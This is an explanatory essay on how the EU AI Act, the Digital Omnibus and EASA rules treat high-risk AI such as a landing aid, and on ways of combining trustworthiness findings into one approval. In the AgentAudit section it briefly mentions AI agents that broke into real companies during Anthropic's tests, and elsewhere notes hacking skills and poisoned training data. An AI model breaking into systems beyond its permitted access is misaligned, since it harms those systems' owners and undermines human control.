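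### Two routes for products

An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an independent body to check that product. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A, such as medical devices and lifts, the Act applies alongside the product law. For products covered by Section B, such as road vehicles and ships, it applies mostly through the sector's own rules.

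Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the Commission must consider the Act's requirements when it makes rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this to other parts of the aviation regulation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an annotated copy of the text, seven more articles gained the same paragraph, under which the requirements "shall be taken into account".

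This is weaker than an order to apply them. It leaves room to adapt a requirement to aircraft, and the Omnibus adds that nothing should interfere with aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures. This is reasonable because EASA already examines aircraft equipment in far more detail than the AI Act would require. However, the strength of the protection depends on rules that don't exist yet.

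Article 108 concerns safety components, and the Omnibus narrowed that term. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the explanatory text, software meant solely for user assistance has no safety function. The landing aid's display would probably still count under the second part of the definition, even if its maker argued that it only assists the pilot, because EASA assumes that misleading guidance could be Hazardous.

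The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so a safety component in a factory robot will have to meet AI requirements through machinery law. The Commission must add those requirements to machinery law so that they apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union set no such deadline for aviation and said only that sector laws would incorporate the requirements "in due course".

### A brain scan, a taxi and a runway

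| | Landing aid | Brain-scan program | Automated taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product law | Aviation regulation | Medical devices regulation | Vehicle approval and safety regulations |
| How the AI requirements arrive | Through aviation rules (Article 108) | Directly, alongside device law | Through vehicle rules (Articles 107 and 109) |
| Who checks the product | Aviation authority | Notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products | National vehicle approval authority |
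| When the AI requirements apply | No fixed date | 2 August 2028 | No fixed date |

The maker of the brain-scan program must comply with both device law and the AI Act, but it can put the evidence in one file and add the AI risks to its existing risk management. The Commission must publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where device law or another Section A law already protects people equally well, so that providers can skip the matching AI Act requirement.

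The two laws treat risk somewhat differently. Under device law, a risk can be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient, while Article 9 doesn't mention benefits. If the program helps doctors find most bleeds sooner, that counts in its favor under device law, whereas in aviation prevented accidents have traditionally counted only by exception. It would be strange if the same program passed one test and failed the other, and the guidelines will have to make clear how the two fit together.

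Automated vehicles have had their own detailed EU rules since 2022, under which the manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable residual risk. A footnote in those rules suggests an indicative figure of one death in 10 million hours of operation. The overall aviation target for large aeroplanes is one catastrophic accident in the same number of hours. Engineers can use these figures as numerical targets in their calculations, but Article 9 alone does not provide one.

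The car in the Tempe crash was a test vehicle, and the NTSB criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. The Omnibus adds Article 60a, which covers real-world trials of Section B products. Before a member state allows such trials to check a system against the AI Act's requirements, it must adopt a framework with detailed conditions and notify the Commission. This would give the authorities an occasion to ask how many people sit in each car and who checks that they are watching the road, though it wouldn't have fixed Uber's software.

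The comparison supports assessing the complete product in all three sectors. The brain-scan program has no physical contact with patients, and its danger depends on how long an unflagged scan waits before someone reviews it.

### Aviation software that the Act covers directly

The sector route applies to products. Annex III of the Act separately lists sensitive uses of AI, and a system with a listed use is normally high-risk in any industry. The list includes software that evaluates learning outcomes in vocational training. It also includes software that allocates work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance.

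The radio test that fails competent trainees with rare accents would probably fall under the first of these, and EASA's survey scenario about assigning crews by family and social habits under the second. Listed systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, but a program that decides who passes could hardly qualify.

The Act will cover some of the cases that EASA's ethics guidance handles worst. Under Article 10, providers must examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not the bias affects safety. They must also register most of these systems in an EU database, so a labour inspectorate could find out that a rostering program exists. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can request the documents they need through the market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale.

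Measuring bias can require sensitive data. To check whether the radio test treats ethnic groups differently, its developer may need data on the trainees' ethnic origin, which data protection law normally protects strictly. A new Article 4a permits the use of such data where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The developer must restrict access and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The European Union extended the permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk class, but did not require bias checks in these cases.

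One odd result is that a flight school's grading software will face binding AI requirements in December 2027, while no date has been set for the landing aid, which could contribute to a crash.

### EASA's rulemaking since 2020

EASA published its first AI roadmap in February 2020 and the first issue of its concept paper, for Level 1 systems, in December 2021. A second roadmap followed in May 2023 and Issue 02 in March 2024. None of these was binding. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, takes Issue 02 as the basis and divides the work into four tasks:

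- a general framework that responds to the AI Act's requirements
- accepted ways of complying with it, and guidance
- changes to the rules for the branches of aviation that Article 108 covers
- changes for other branches, such as aerodromes

The document lists 17 sets of rules that may need amendment. They range from aircraft certification to ground handling.

EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and left it open for comment for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which seems to correspond to the first two tasks. The second proposal, which was due in 2026, is at least as important because general specifications have little effect on the landing aid until the certification rules refer to them. EASA's list of its recent AI work for the Asia-Pacific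 conference in September 2026 did not include a second proposal.

The AI Act explains most of the proposal's changes to Issue 02 on ethics. Waller compares EASA's ethics objectives with Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14. The ethics-based assessment now identifies risks that using the system may introduce, which matches the first step of Article 9. The broader rule on unfair bias matches Article 10. The proposal moves over-reliance to the human factors requirements, the natural counterpart of Article 14, and moves telling users that they are dealing with AI to explainability.

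EASA's demands on attachment and social acceptability go beyond Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. A company that fails to meet one could fairly ask which of the Act's requirements EASA was implementing. EASA might reply that the Act sets a minimum and that aviation depends on public confidence.

EASA told Halldale that the rules would at first limit how critical an AI-based function can be, which continues the approach of Issue 02. For tools that approved organisations use, such as a maintenance assistant, EASA favours a risk-based filter. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that reflects the risk. A maintenance assistant would fit the first case if the mechanic reads the approved manual before every repair, but a hurried mechanic might skip the manual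 and rely on the assistant.

Issue 02 already names most of the attacks that Article 15 covers. The main difference is that EASA's objectives concern only attacks that affect safety, while Article 15 also covers attacks on confidentiality. Part-IS, which EASA lists among the rules it may amend, would be a sensible place to deal with poisoned training data.

### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for products. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

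Products that reach the market before the deadline are also exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells one unit of the brain-scan program in July 2028, it can keep selling identical units without meeting those requirements. If retraining counts as a significant change, the company has a reason to keep selling an old network when better data are available. Otherwise, the program could change a good deal without anyone checking it against the Act.

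Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed the problem. This assessment is largely right so far for the brain-scan program, because its Article 9 requirements will be the same in 2028 as they would have been in 2027. It is less true of machinery, which moved to a different regulatory route.

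The missing standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

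The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others, including those on risk management and trustworthiness, were still in development. The maker of the brain-scan program can therefore follow a recognised standard for organising its company, but has none for judging whether a residual risk is acceptable. Aviation depends less on these standards because EASA plans its own accepted means of compliance.

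### Duties on models as such

The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as large language models, as well as AI systems. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to document each model, give companies that build on it information about its capabilities and limits, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. These duties apply whatever products the model is used in. The documentation must include the model's known or estimated energy consumption, which is one of the Act's few environmental requirements.

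Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce risks that could spread widely through society. They must protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This measure is rough, but a regulator can apply it before anyone knows what the model will be used for.

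These duties suit dangers that come from the model itself, such as the hacking skills in Anthropic's tests. They are less useful for deciding whether a particular product is safe. An airline that builds a troubleshooting assistant on someone else's model will learn more about the model than it could before the Act, but it can't learn from a summary of the training text how often the assistant picks the wrong page of the manual.

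Standards are even further behind for models than for systems. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any for models by October 2026 and pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models. The Omnibus also gives it sole charge of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group, with exceptions where a specialised authority already supervises the sector.

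## Whether the findings can be joined in one judgement

At the end of a trustworthiness analysis, the maker of the landing aid has a failure probability, a list of attacks rated by difficulty, and written answers about skills, privacy and fairness. The authority has to turn these findings into a yes or a no. They share no unit, so someone has to decide whether a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

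An authority could join the findings in one judgement in four ways. It could approve only a system that passes every separate assessment. It could convert the findings into numbers and combine them in a single score. It could ask for an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Or it could ask a panel of people with different expertise and interests to make the judgement.

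### Separate gates

Gates suit failures that no other merit can excuse. A landing aid that anyone in the hangar can reprogram over a wireless connection should fail, however accurate it is. Gates also let specialists judge only what falls within their own field, so a security engineer never has to decide how much a pilot's privacy is worth.

EASA has no formula for joining the findings, but it always requires all three assessments in full. An applicant can't make up for a gap in them later. Safety risk mitigation, which protects against shortfalls in learning assurance or explainability, is "not aimed at compensating partial coverage" of the trustworthiness analysis.

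If nobody can fully explain how the runway network reaches its answers, the applicant could compensate by adding a monitor that blocks suspicious outputs and a switch that lets the pilot turn the guidance off. It could not use the same monitor to make up for a missing study of skill loss or a security assessment that left out the labelling contractor.

EASA's gates vary widely in how strict their thresholds are, though. The safety gate's threshold is quantitative, while the radio test that fails trainees with rare accents might pass all three gates because its bias endangers no aircraft. Gates also can't distinguish a system that barely passes from an excellent one, and they can reject a system that narrowly fails one test but would still be much better than what pilots use today.

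### A single score

A buyer choosing among forty products can't study a safety file for each one. A single score lets the buyer rank the products, and lets a regulator see whether an update made a product better or worse. The score's designers also have to write down their priorities as weights, whereas a panel can leave its priorities vague. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) starts from the practical need to reduce many results to one when picking the most trustworthy model from a set.

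An invented example shows the problem: system A scores 0.9 on safety, 0.9 on security and 0.3 on ethics, while system B scores 0.68 on each.

| Rule | System A | System B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.70 | 0.68 | A |
| Weighted mean, one half on ethics and one quarter on each of the others | 0.60 | 0.68 | B |
| Lowest of the three scores | 0.30 | 0.68 | B |
| Gates at 0.5 | Fails | Passes | B |
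| Gates at 0.7 | Fails | Fails | Neither |

The systems are the same in every row, and only the rule changes. Each rule contains a judgement about what matters, including the plain mean, which looks neutral because nobody seems to have chosen any weights. Under the plain mean, a gain of 0.1 on safety fully offsets a loss of 0.1 on ethics, which few people would accept if asked directly.

The result is also fragile. If ethics has weight *w* and safety and security share the rest, A's score is:

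0.9 × (1 − *w*) + 0.3 × *w* = 0.9 − 0.6*w*

This equals B's 0.68 when *w* is about 0.37. A wins with a weight of one third, and B wins with a weight of 0.4. A committee is unlikely to have good reasons for choosing one of these weights over the other.

The choice of headings can also change how much weight safety and security get, even if nobody has decided that they matter more or less. In EASA's scheme, they are two of three assessments, so a plain mean would give them two thirds of the total weight. In the EU's list of seven requirements, both fall mainly under one requirement, technical robustness and safety, so a plain mean would give them about one seventh.

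Which system has the higher mean also depends on the scale. Suppose a more lenient assessor gives B 0.8 for safety instead of 0.68. The order on every heading is unchanged, but B now has the higher mean (0.72 to 0.70). A mean only makes sense if a step of 0.1 is worth the same everywhere on every scale, and it isn't obvious how to establish that for a failure rate and an interview about skill loss.

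*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* accepts plain averaging across datasets that measure the same characteristic, but calls it troublesome across different characteristics because it ignores what users care about. It favours sampling users' preferences instead. In a very simple version, a computer could draw the three weights at random, with every combination equally likely. A would then score higher than B in about 60% of draws. This result is more informative than "0.70 to 0.68" because it shows how much the ranking depends on values. However, treating all combinations as equally likely is another choice.

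Two papers respond to the problem differently. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) accepts that weights and rules depend on the context and on whoever designs the score, and proposes that providers declare and justify them in a standard format that oversight bodies can audit. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) rejects averaging as a way to establish trustworthiness. It draws on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, in which each dimension of a good life protects something different and needs its own threshold. A system might earn a high total by stating its uncertainty clearly and citing its sources, yet give one group no good reason to rely on it because it fails to treat that group's standpoint as legitimate.

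The second position is stronger for approval decisions. A high total does not help the trainees whom the radio test wrongly fails, even if its designers declared the weights openly. Declared weights are still useful for less final purposes, such as tracking one product over time. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* itself allows composite scores as summaries of broad performance.

### Attempts to put a number on trustworthiness

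Engineers were looking for a common measure before the EU had a law on AI. In *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, Putzer and Wozniak (2020) proposed a "Trustworthiness Performance Level", a one-dimensional rating attached to each requirement. An AI development team would receive the requirements with their levels and deliver a component with a figure for confidence in it. The rating was meant to guide the development of components, much as an assurance level does, not to grade the finished product. Putzer and Wozniak warned that the earlier step of combining safety, security and other aspects needs special care. They reported no trial and left the calculation of the confidence figure to later papers.

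Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, went further by aiming for a yes-or-no decision. They borrow from automated driving, where the risks of a lane change can differ greatly between a motorway and a city. Their method adds up several residual risks and compares the total with a threshold. For deployment, one term is the difference between the conditions in which people will use the system and those its developers designed it for. Another is the conditions of use divided by the part of them the system can handle.

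Taken literally, the formulas don't produce a usable quantity. Suppose pilots will use the landing aid on 100 equally common kinds of approach, its developers designed it for 90, and it has the skills for 80. The first term is 10 as a count of approaches or 0.1 as a share, and the second is 100/80, or 1.25, in both cases, so the total is either 11.25 or 1.35. A system that covered everything would still score 1, and neither term depends on how bad a failure would be. Comparing actual use with intended use is a sound idea, and would have been useful for the Tempe crash, but the sum looks more exact than it is. Stettinger and colleagues also acknowledge that a meaningful threshold is difficult to set before deployment and needs a consensus in society.

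A more unusual proposal, *Bridging ethical principles and algorithmic methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025), aims to make self-assessment less subjective by using algorithms from web search. It represents an AI system as a network in which arrows connect the system's components to aspects of the EU requirements. It then applies PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links that point to them, and TrustRank, a variant that spreads trust outwards from nodes that people have marked as trusted.

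Papademas and colleagues tried TrustRank on two hypothetical diagrams, one for technical robustness with four aspects and 13 components, and one for transparency with three aspects and 11 components. They ran it on each diagram with six different sets of trusted nodes, and the scores changed with the set. Reversing the arrows also changes which nodes tend to score highly. The results therefore still depend on subjective choices about how to draw the arrows and which nodes to mark as trusted. A deeper problem is that the scores depend on the diagram and not on how the system behaves. Two landing aids with the same parts and the same trusted nodes would receive identical scores even if an attacker had poisoned the network in one of them. Papademas and colleagues recognise that connections alone can't capture trustworthiness, and present the method as a complement to other assessments. It may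 be useful for finding components on which many requirements depend.

### Scores and judgements with a floor

Some methods combine a pass/fail rule with room for justified trade-offs. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, first published in German in 2021. The assessor works through six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Each gets a risk analysis, objectives, measures and a written verdict. The final step is to assess the dimensions together. A system with even one unacceptable residual risk cannot be labelled "trustworthy", and if the remaining risks conflict, the developer has to justify the trade-off.

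The Fraunhofer catalogue is a manual for developers and auditors, so it offers procedures more than results. *A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, 2023) builds on the catalogue and adds separate checks of the data. According to the paper, an assessor using the catalogue sets aside any dimension with low risk. EASA doesn't allow this. Its stricter rule requires more paperwork, but it prevents an applicant from skipping the ethics-based assessment because of a quick first guess.

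*AgentAudit* (2026), a successor, does something similar with numbers. It is a framework for evaluating AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks using tools. It calculates a weighted total out of 100 from ten scores, including those for memory, tool selection and security. Because nine good scores can hide one terrible one, it caps the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or lower. Several agents have published totals of exactly 30 because of this cap. *AgentAudit* also reports a separate confidence figure for each part.

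The cap is a clear improvement on a bare average, but it means a small change in one score can sharply lower the total. If the same rule applied to system A, with ethics among the critical parts, A's ethics score of 30 out of 100 would be just high enough to avoid the cap, and its total would be 70. One point less on ethics would cut the total to 30. The confidence figures matter because a small measurement error could decide the outcome.

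Someone also has to choose which parts can trigger the cap. *AgentAudit* scores alignment (roughly, whether an agent does what people intend) separately, but a low alignment score doesn't trigger the cap. With equal weights, an agent that scored 90 on every other part and zero on alignment would get a total of 81. That total would have been very misleading for the agents that broke into real companies during Anthropic's tests.

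### Assurance cases

Putzer and Wozniak define an assurance case as a convincing, structured, evidence-based argument that a system is sufficiently trustworthy. The applicant states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. The table outlines part of an assurance case for the landing aid.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
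| Misleading guidance is rare enough | Tests on separate approaches; analysis of the tracker | The test approaches resemble real ones |
| An attacker can't easily cause it | Attacks by testers who know the design | The key that signs updates stays secret |
| Pilots can still land without the display | Simulator tests after six months of use | Private pilots practise with the display off |
| The protections don't defeat each other | A joint review by safety, security and human factors staff | The reviewers thought of the important combinations |

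In this format, a failure rate, an attack rating and a simulator study can all support the same main claim without anyone converting them to a common unit. The last row does not fit naturally into a scheme of gates, because it belongs to none of the three assessments. If an assumption fails in service, the authority can also see which claims depend on it. For example, if the signing key were stolen, the second claim would need new evidence but the third would not.

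The applicant writes the case, however, and wants it to succeed. A long, well-organised argument can persuade a tired reviewer while leaving out a hazard that nobody considered. To guard against this, the reviewer can ask what evidence would show each claim to be false and whether anyone has looked for it. The word "sufficiently" in the definition is harder to deal with, because the argument can't settle how safe or how fair is enough and only makes it easier to find where someone decided that.

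### A mixed panel

Z-Inspection, a process that Roberto Zicari and colleagues published in 2021, relies on discussion. A team from different fields, which might include engineers, lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the area of use, works through scenarios of how people would use a system. The team looks for ethical problems and tensions between values, relates them to the EU's seven requirements and makes recommendations.

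A panel can notice things that a form leaves out. A flying instructor might point out that pilots will use the landing aid most on the difficult approaches where they most need practice. A panel also has a better claim to decide what is acceptable, because it would be difficult to involve the right people through a formula. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that such decisions unavoidably depend on values, and that people with the legitimacy to speak for fundamental rights and the public interest should have a say in them.

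EASA already includes a little of this. To meet its provision on continuous ethical assessment, it expects an organisation to set up an AI ethics review board. It also expects a channel through which suppliers, workers and others can report risks or bias. But a board inside the company is much less independent than an outside panel, because its members' jobs may depend on the product.

Two panels could reach different conclusions about the same system, and whoever chooses the members has a lot of influence. Discussion also can't establish a failure rate. If the members disagree, the panel needs a rule for deciding, which brings back the problem of how to combine the findings. Giving each member a veto turns the panel into a set of gates, while a majority vote is more like a weighted score, with the weights set by the number of seats. A panel therefore seems most useful for the conflicts that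 remain after specialists have checked the facts.

### More data for fairness, less for privacy

The data minimisation principle in EU data protection law allows an organisation to use only the personal data it needs for its purpose, while EASA wants datasets to be complete and representative. These demands rarely conflict for runway pictures, but they do for the radio test, because its developer can't check how the program treats rare accents without recordings of people who have them and a note of each person's accent.

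Measuring a failure rate precisely takes many trainees. Suppose a quarter of competent trainees with rare accents fail. If the developer tests 20 trainees from this group, the measured rate has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. The margin is about 8.5 points with 100 trainees and about 4 with 400, because halving it takes four times as many trainees.

Part of the conflict disappears because minimisation forbids only unnecessary data, and if the purpose includes a check for bias, the data for that check are necessary. The law now permits the use of even sensitive data for this, under conditions. The remaining question is how precise the check should be. With a margin of 19 points, it could miss serious unfairness. Narrowing the margin from 4 points to 2 would need 1,600 people and would probably change nobody's decision.

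The burden is also unequal, because the developer may need the same number of recordings from each group, which makes members of a small group much more likely to have their voices on file. They also have the most to gain from a fair test. The developer could ask for volunteers, store the accent labels apart from names, and delete both after the check. Synthetic voices would spare people's privacy, but they may lack the features that cause the errors. The developer can't derive any of these choices from a privacy score or a fairness score, and it would make sense to ask some of the trainees about them.

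### Recording the cockpit

The landing aid's recordings help with safety monitoring and accident investigations, but they also show how each pilot flies. The developer would need more data, such as video from a camera that tracks pilots' eyes, to find out whether pilots have stopped looking outside. Pilots have good reason to worry about who gets that video.

Less privacy does not always mean more safety. Pilots who expect punishment may avoid reporting mistakes, which would make the safety data worse. Recording also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. Uber filmed its operators but rarely looked at the film, so the operators lost privacy for little gain in safety.

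The developer could record the view ahead and the network's outputs on every approach, since a rare error might otherwise go unnoticed. It needs to film the pilot on only a sample of approaches. If 1,000 pilots each make 100 approaches a year and the camera films one in 20, the developer gets 5,000 recordings, enough to see whether pilots in general are losing the habit of looking out, but only about five of each pilot. Access rules could keep these recordings from employers but let accident investigators see them.

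Someone could still identify the pilot by combining the outward recordings with a logbook, so the conflict isn't fully resolved. Separate gates might never have led to this design, because a safety team and a privacy team could both do their jobs properly while one asked for film of every approach and the other for none.

### Whether rights can be traded against risk

Trade-offs like these assume that a little privacy can be exchanged for a little safety. But *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) points out that, under the 2019 guidelines of the EU's Expert Group, some rights, including human dignity, are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". The group also said in the guidelines that a system should not go ahead in its proposed form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

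European law does allow limits on privacy, but only for a legitimate aim and only as far as they are necessary and proportionate. Necessity has to be established before the benefits of a measure are weighed against the loss of privacy. If a simple check that the pilot responds to a message would protect a flight just as well as measuring brain activity would, the measurement is unnecessary, and its safety benefit doesn't count in its favour. A score that added points for safety and subtracted some for privacy might still approve the more intrusive device.

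One objection is that safety protects a right too, the right to life, so refusing to trade means letting some people die for the sake of other people's rights. This is a serious argument for accepting some limits on privacy in a cockpit. It is a less persuasive argument against all absolute limits, because there is usually another way to get most of the safety. A court still has to use judgement when it decides what counts as a violation of dignity, but deciding where a limit lies is different from letting a company cross it whenever the benefits are large enough.

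So an authority can trade some rights against risk, within limits and in a set order, but should treat others as gates that the system must pass. A single unrestricted score is the least suitable of the four methods for this.

### Is trustworthiness just acceptable risk?

Laux and colleagues studied the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act alongside research on trust in AI in the public sector. They make the broader criticism that the proposal conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. It bans systems with unacceptable risks and allows high-risk systems onto the market if the residual risk is acceptable, a test that Article 9 of the final Act keeps.

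They object first that developers would mostly make the judgement under the proposal. Developers have expertise but also a product to sell, and the proposal gave the people affected by a system's decisions no defined role. They also object to declaring a complex system trustworthy before anyone has used it, because they think trustworthiness has to be established and maintained through repeated controls, communication and accountability. After the Act's adoption, *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust* (Solaiman, 2025) raised a related concern about healthcare, where trust also depends on relationships between patients, providers and regulators.

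*Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development* (2022) distinguishes the legal notion of trustworthiness from the ethical one. On this reading, the draft law gave the word a technical meaning, the management of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That needn't involve any confusion, but the reply is weaker because lawyers aren't the only people who use the word. The EU also hopes that calling AI trustworthy will encourage people to use it, and most of them will take the word in its ordinary sense.

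*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more substantial defence. It interprets the Act as using risk to assign stand-ins for trustworthiness, such as the CE marking on a high-risk product. Someone who sees the marking can rely on more than the product's past performance, because a provider has certified it and regulators oversee the process. This explains well how a patient could sensibly trust a brain-scan program they can't examine. It also raises again the question of who carries out the checks.

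*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* keeps the idea of acceptable risk and tries to improve how people apply it. It argues that the Commission's draft requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" would not necessarily promote trustworthiness, despite sounding strict. It argues instead for a standard of reasonableness, with input from stakeholders.

Laux and colleagues are right about who decides, and the final Act only partly addresses their point. Their point about timing is weaker as an objection to approval as such. An authority has to say yes or no on a particular day, but it can do so without claiming that the answer will hold forever. Similarly, a driving licence records what someone could do on the day of the test, and the police can still take it away.

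### Relied on but not trusted

Some philosophers think a machine shouldn't be called trustworthy, whatever procedure is used to assess it. Mark Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. Someone who trusts another person to do something is confident that the person will do it, believes the person is competent, and is vulnerable if it goes wrong. All three conditions can hold when someone relies on AI. But Ryan thinks trust also involves the possibility of betrayal, and a belief that the other person acts out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. Current AI has no feelings towards its users and can't take responsibility, so it doesn't meet these further conditions.

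Ryan argues that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they would be foolish to trust him. Similarly, someone whose computer won't start feels disappointed but not betrayed. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about AI in medicine.

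The replies mostly question the comparison with people. *Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 response to commentators, observes that people say all the time that they trust their well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old one. A theory on which they are all mistaken needs to explain why. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* objects that Ryan applies the standards of human relationships to machines without showing that they belong there. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* agrees that only moral agents can be trustworthy in the full sense, but accepts that people may call a technology trustworthy to refer indirectly to those who made and deployed it.

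The dispute changes little about the evidence for the landing aid. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an assessor asks whether the aid meets stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and would run the same tests if the standard used the word "reliable". But "reliable" would be a poor substitute in one respect, because a program can be reliable and still unfair, as a radio test would be if it wrongly failed the same trainees every time.

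Ryan's practical worry deserves more attention than the definition. If a company can say that the AI broke someone's trust, it may escape some of the blame for a system that it designed, sold and profited from. Ryan accepts trusting the people and organisations behind a system, and wants them to stay responsible for it. An authority could therefore name the responsible company in its approval. Instead of certifying that "this landing aid is trustworthy", it would do better to certify that the company has shown that the aid meets specified requirements under specified conditions, and must answer for it if it doesn't.
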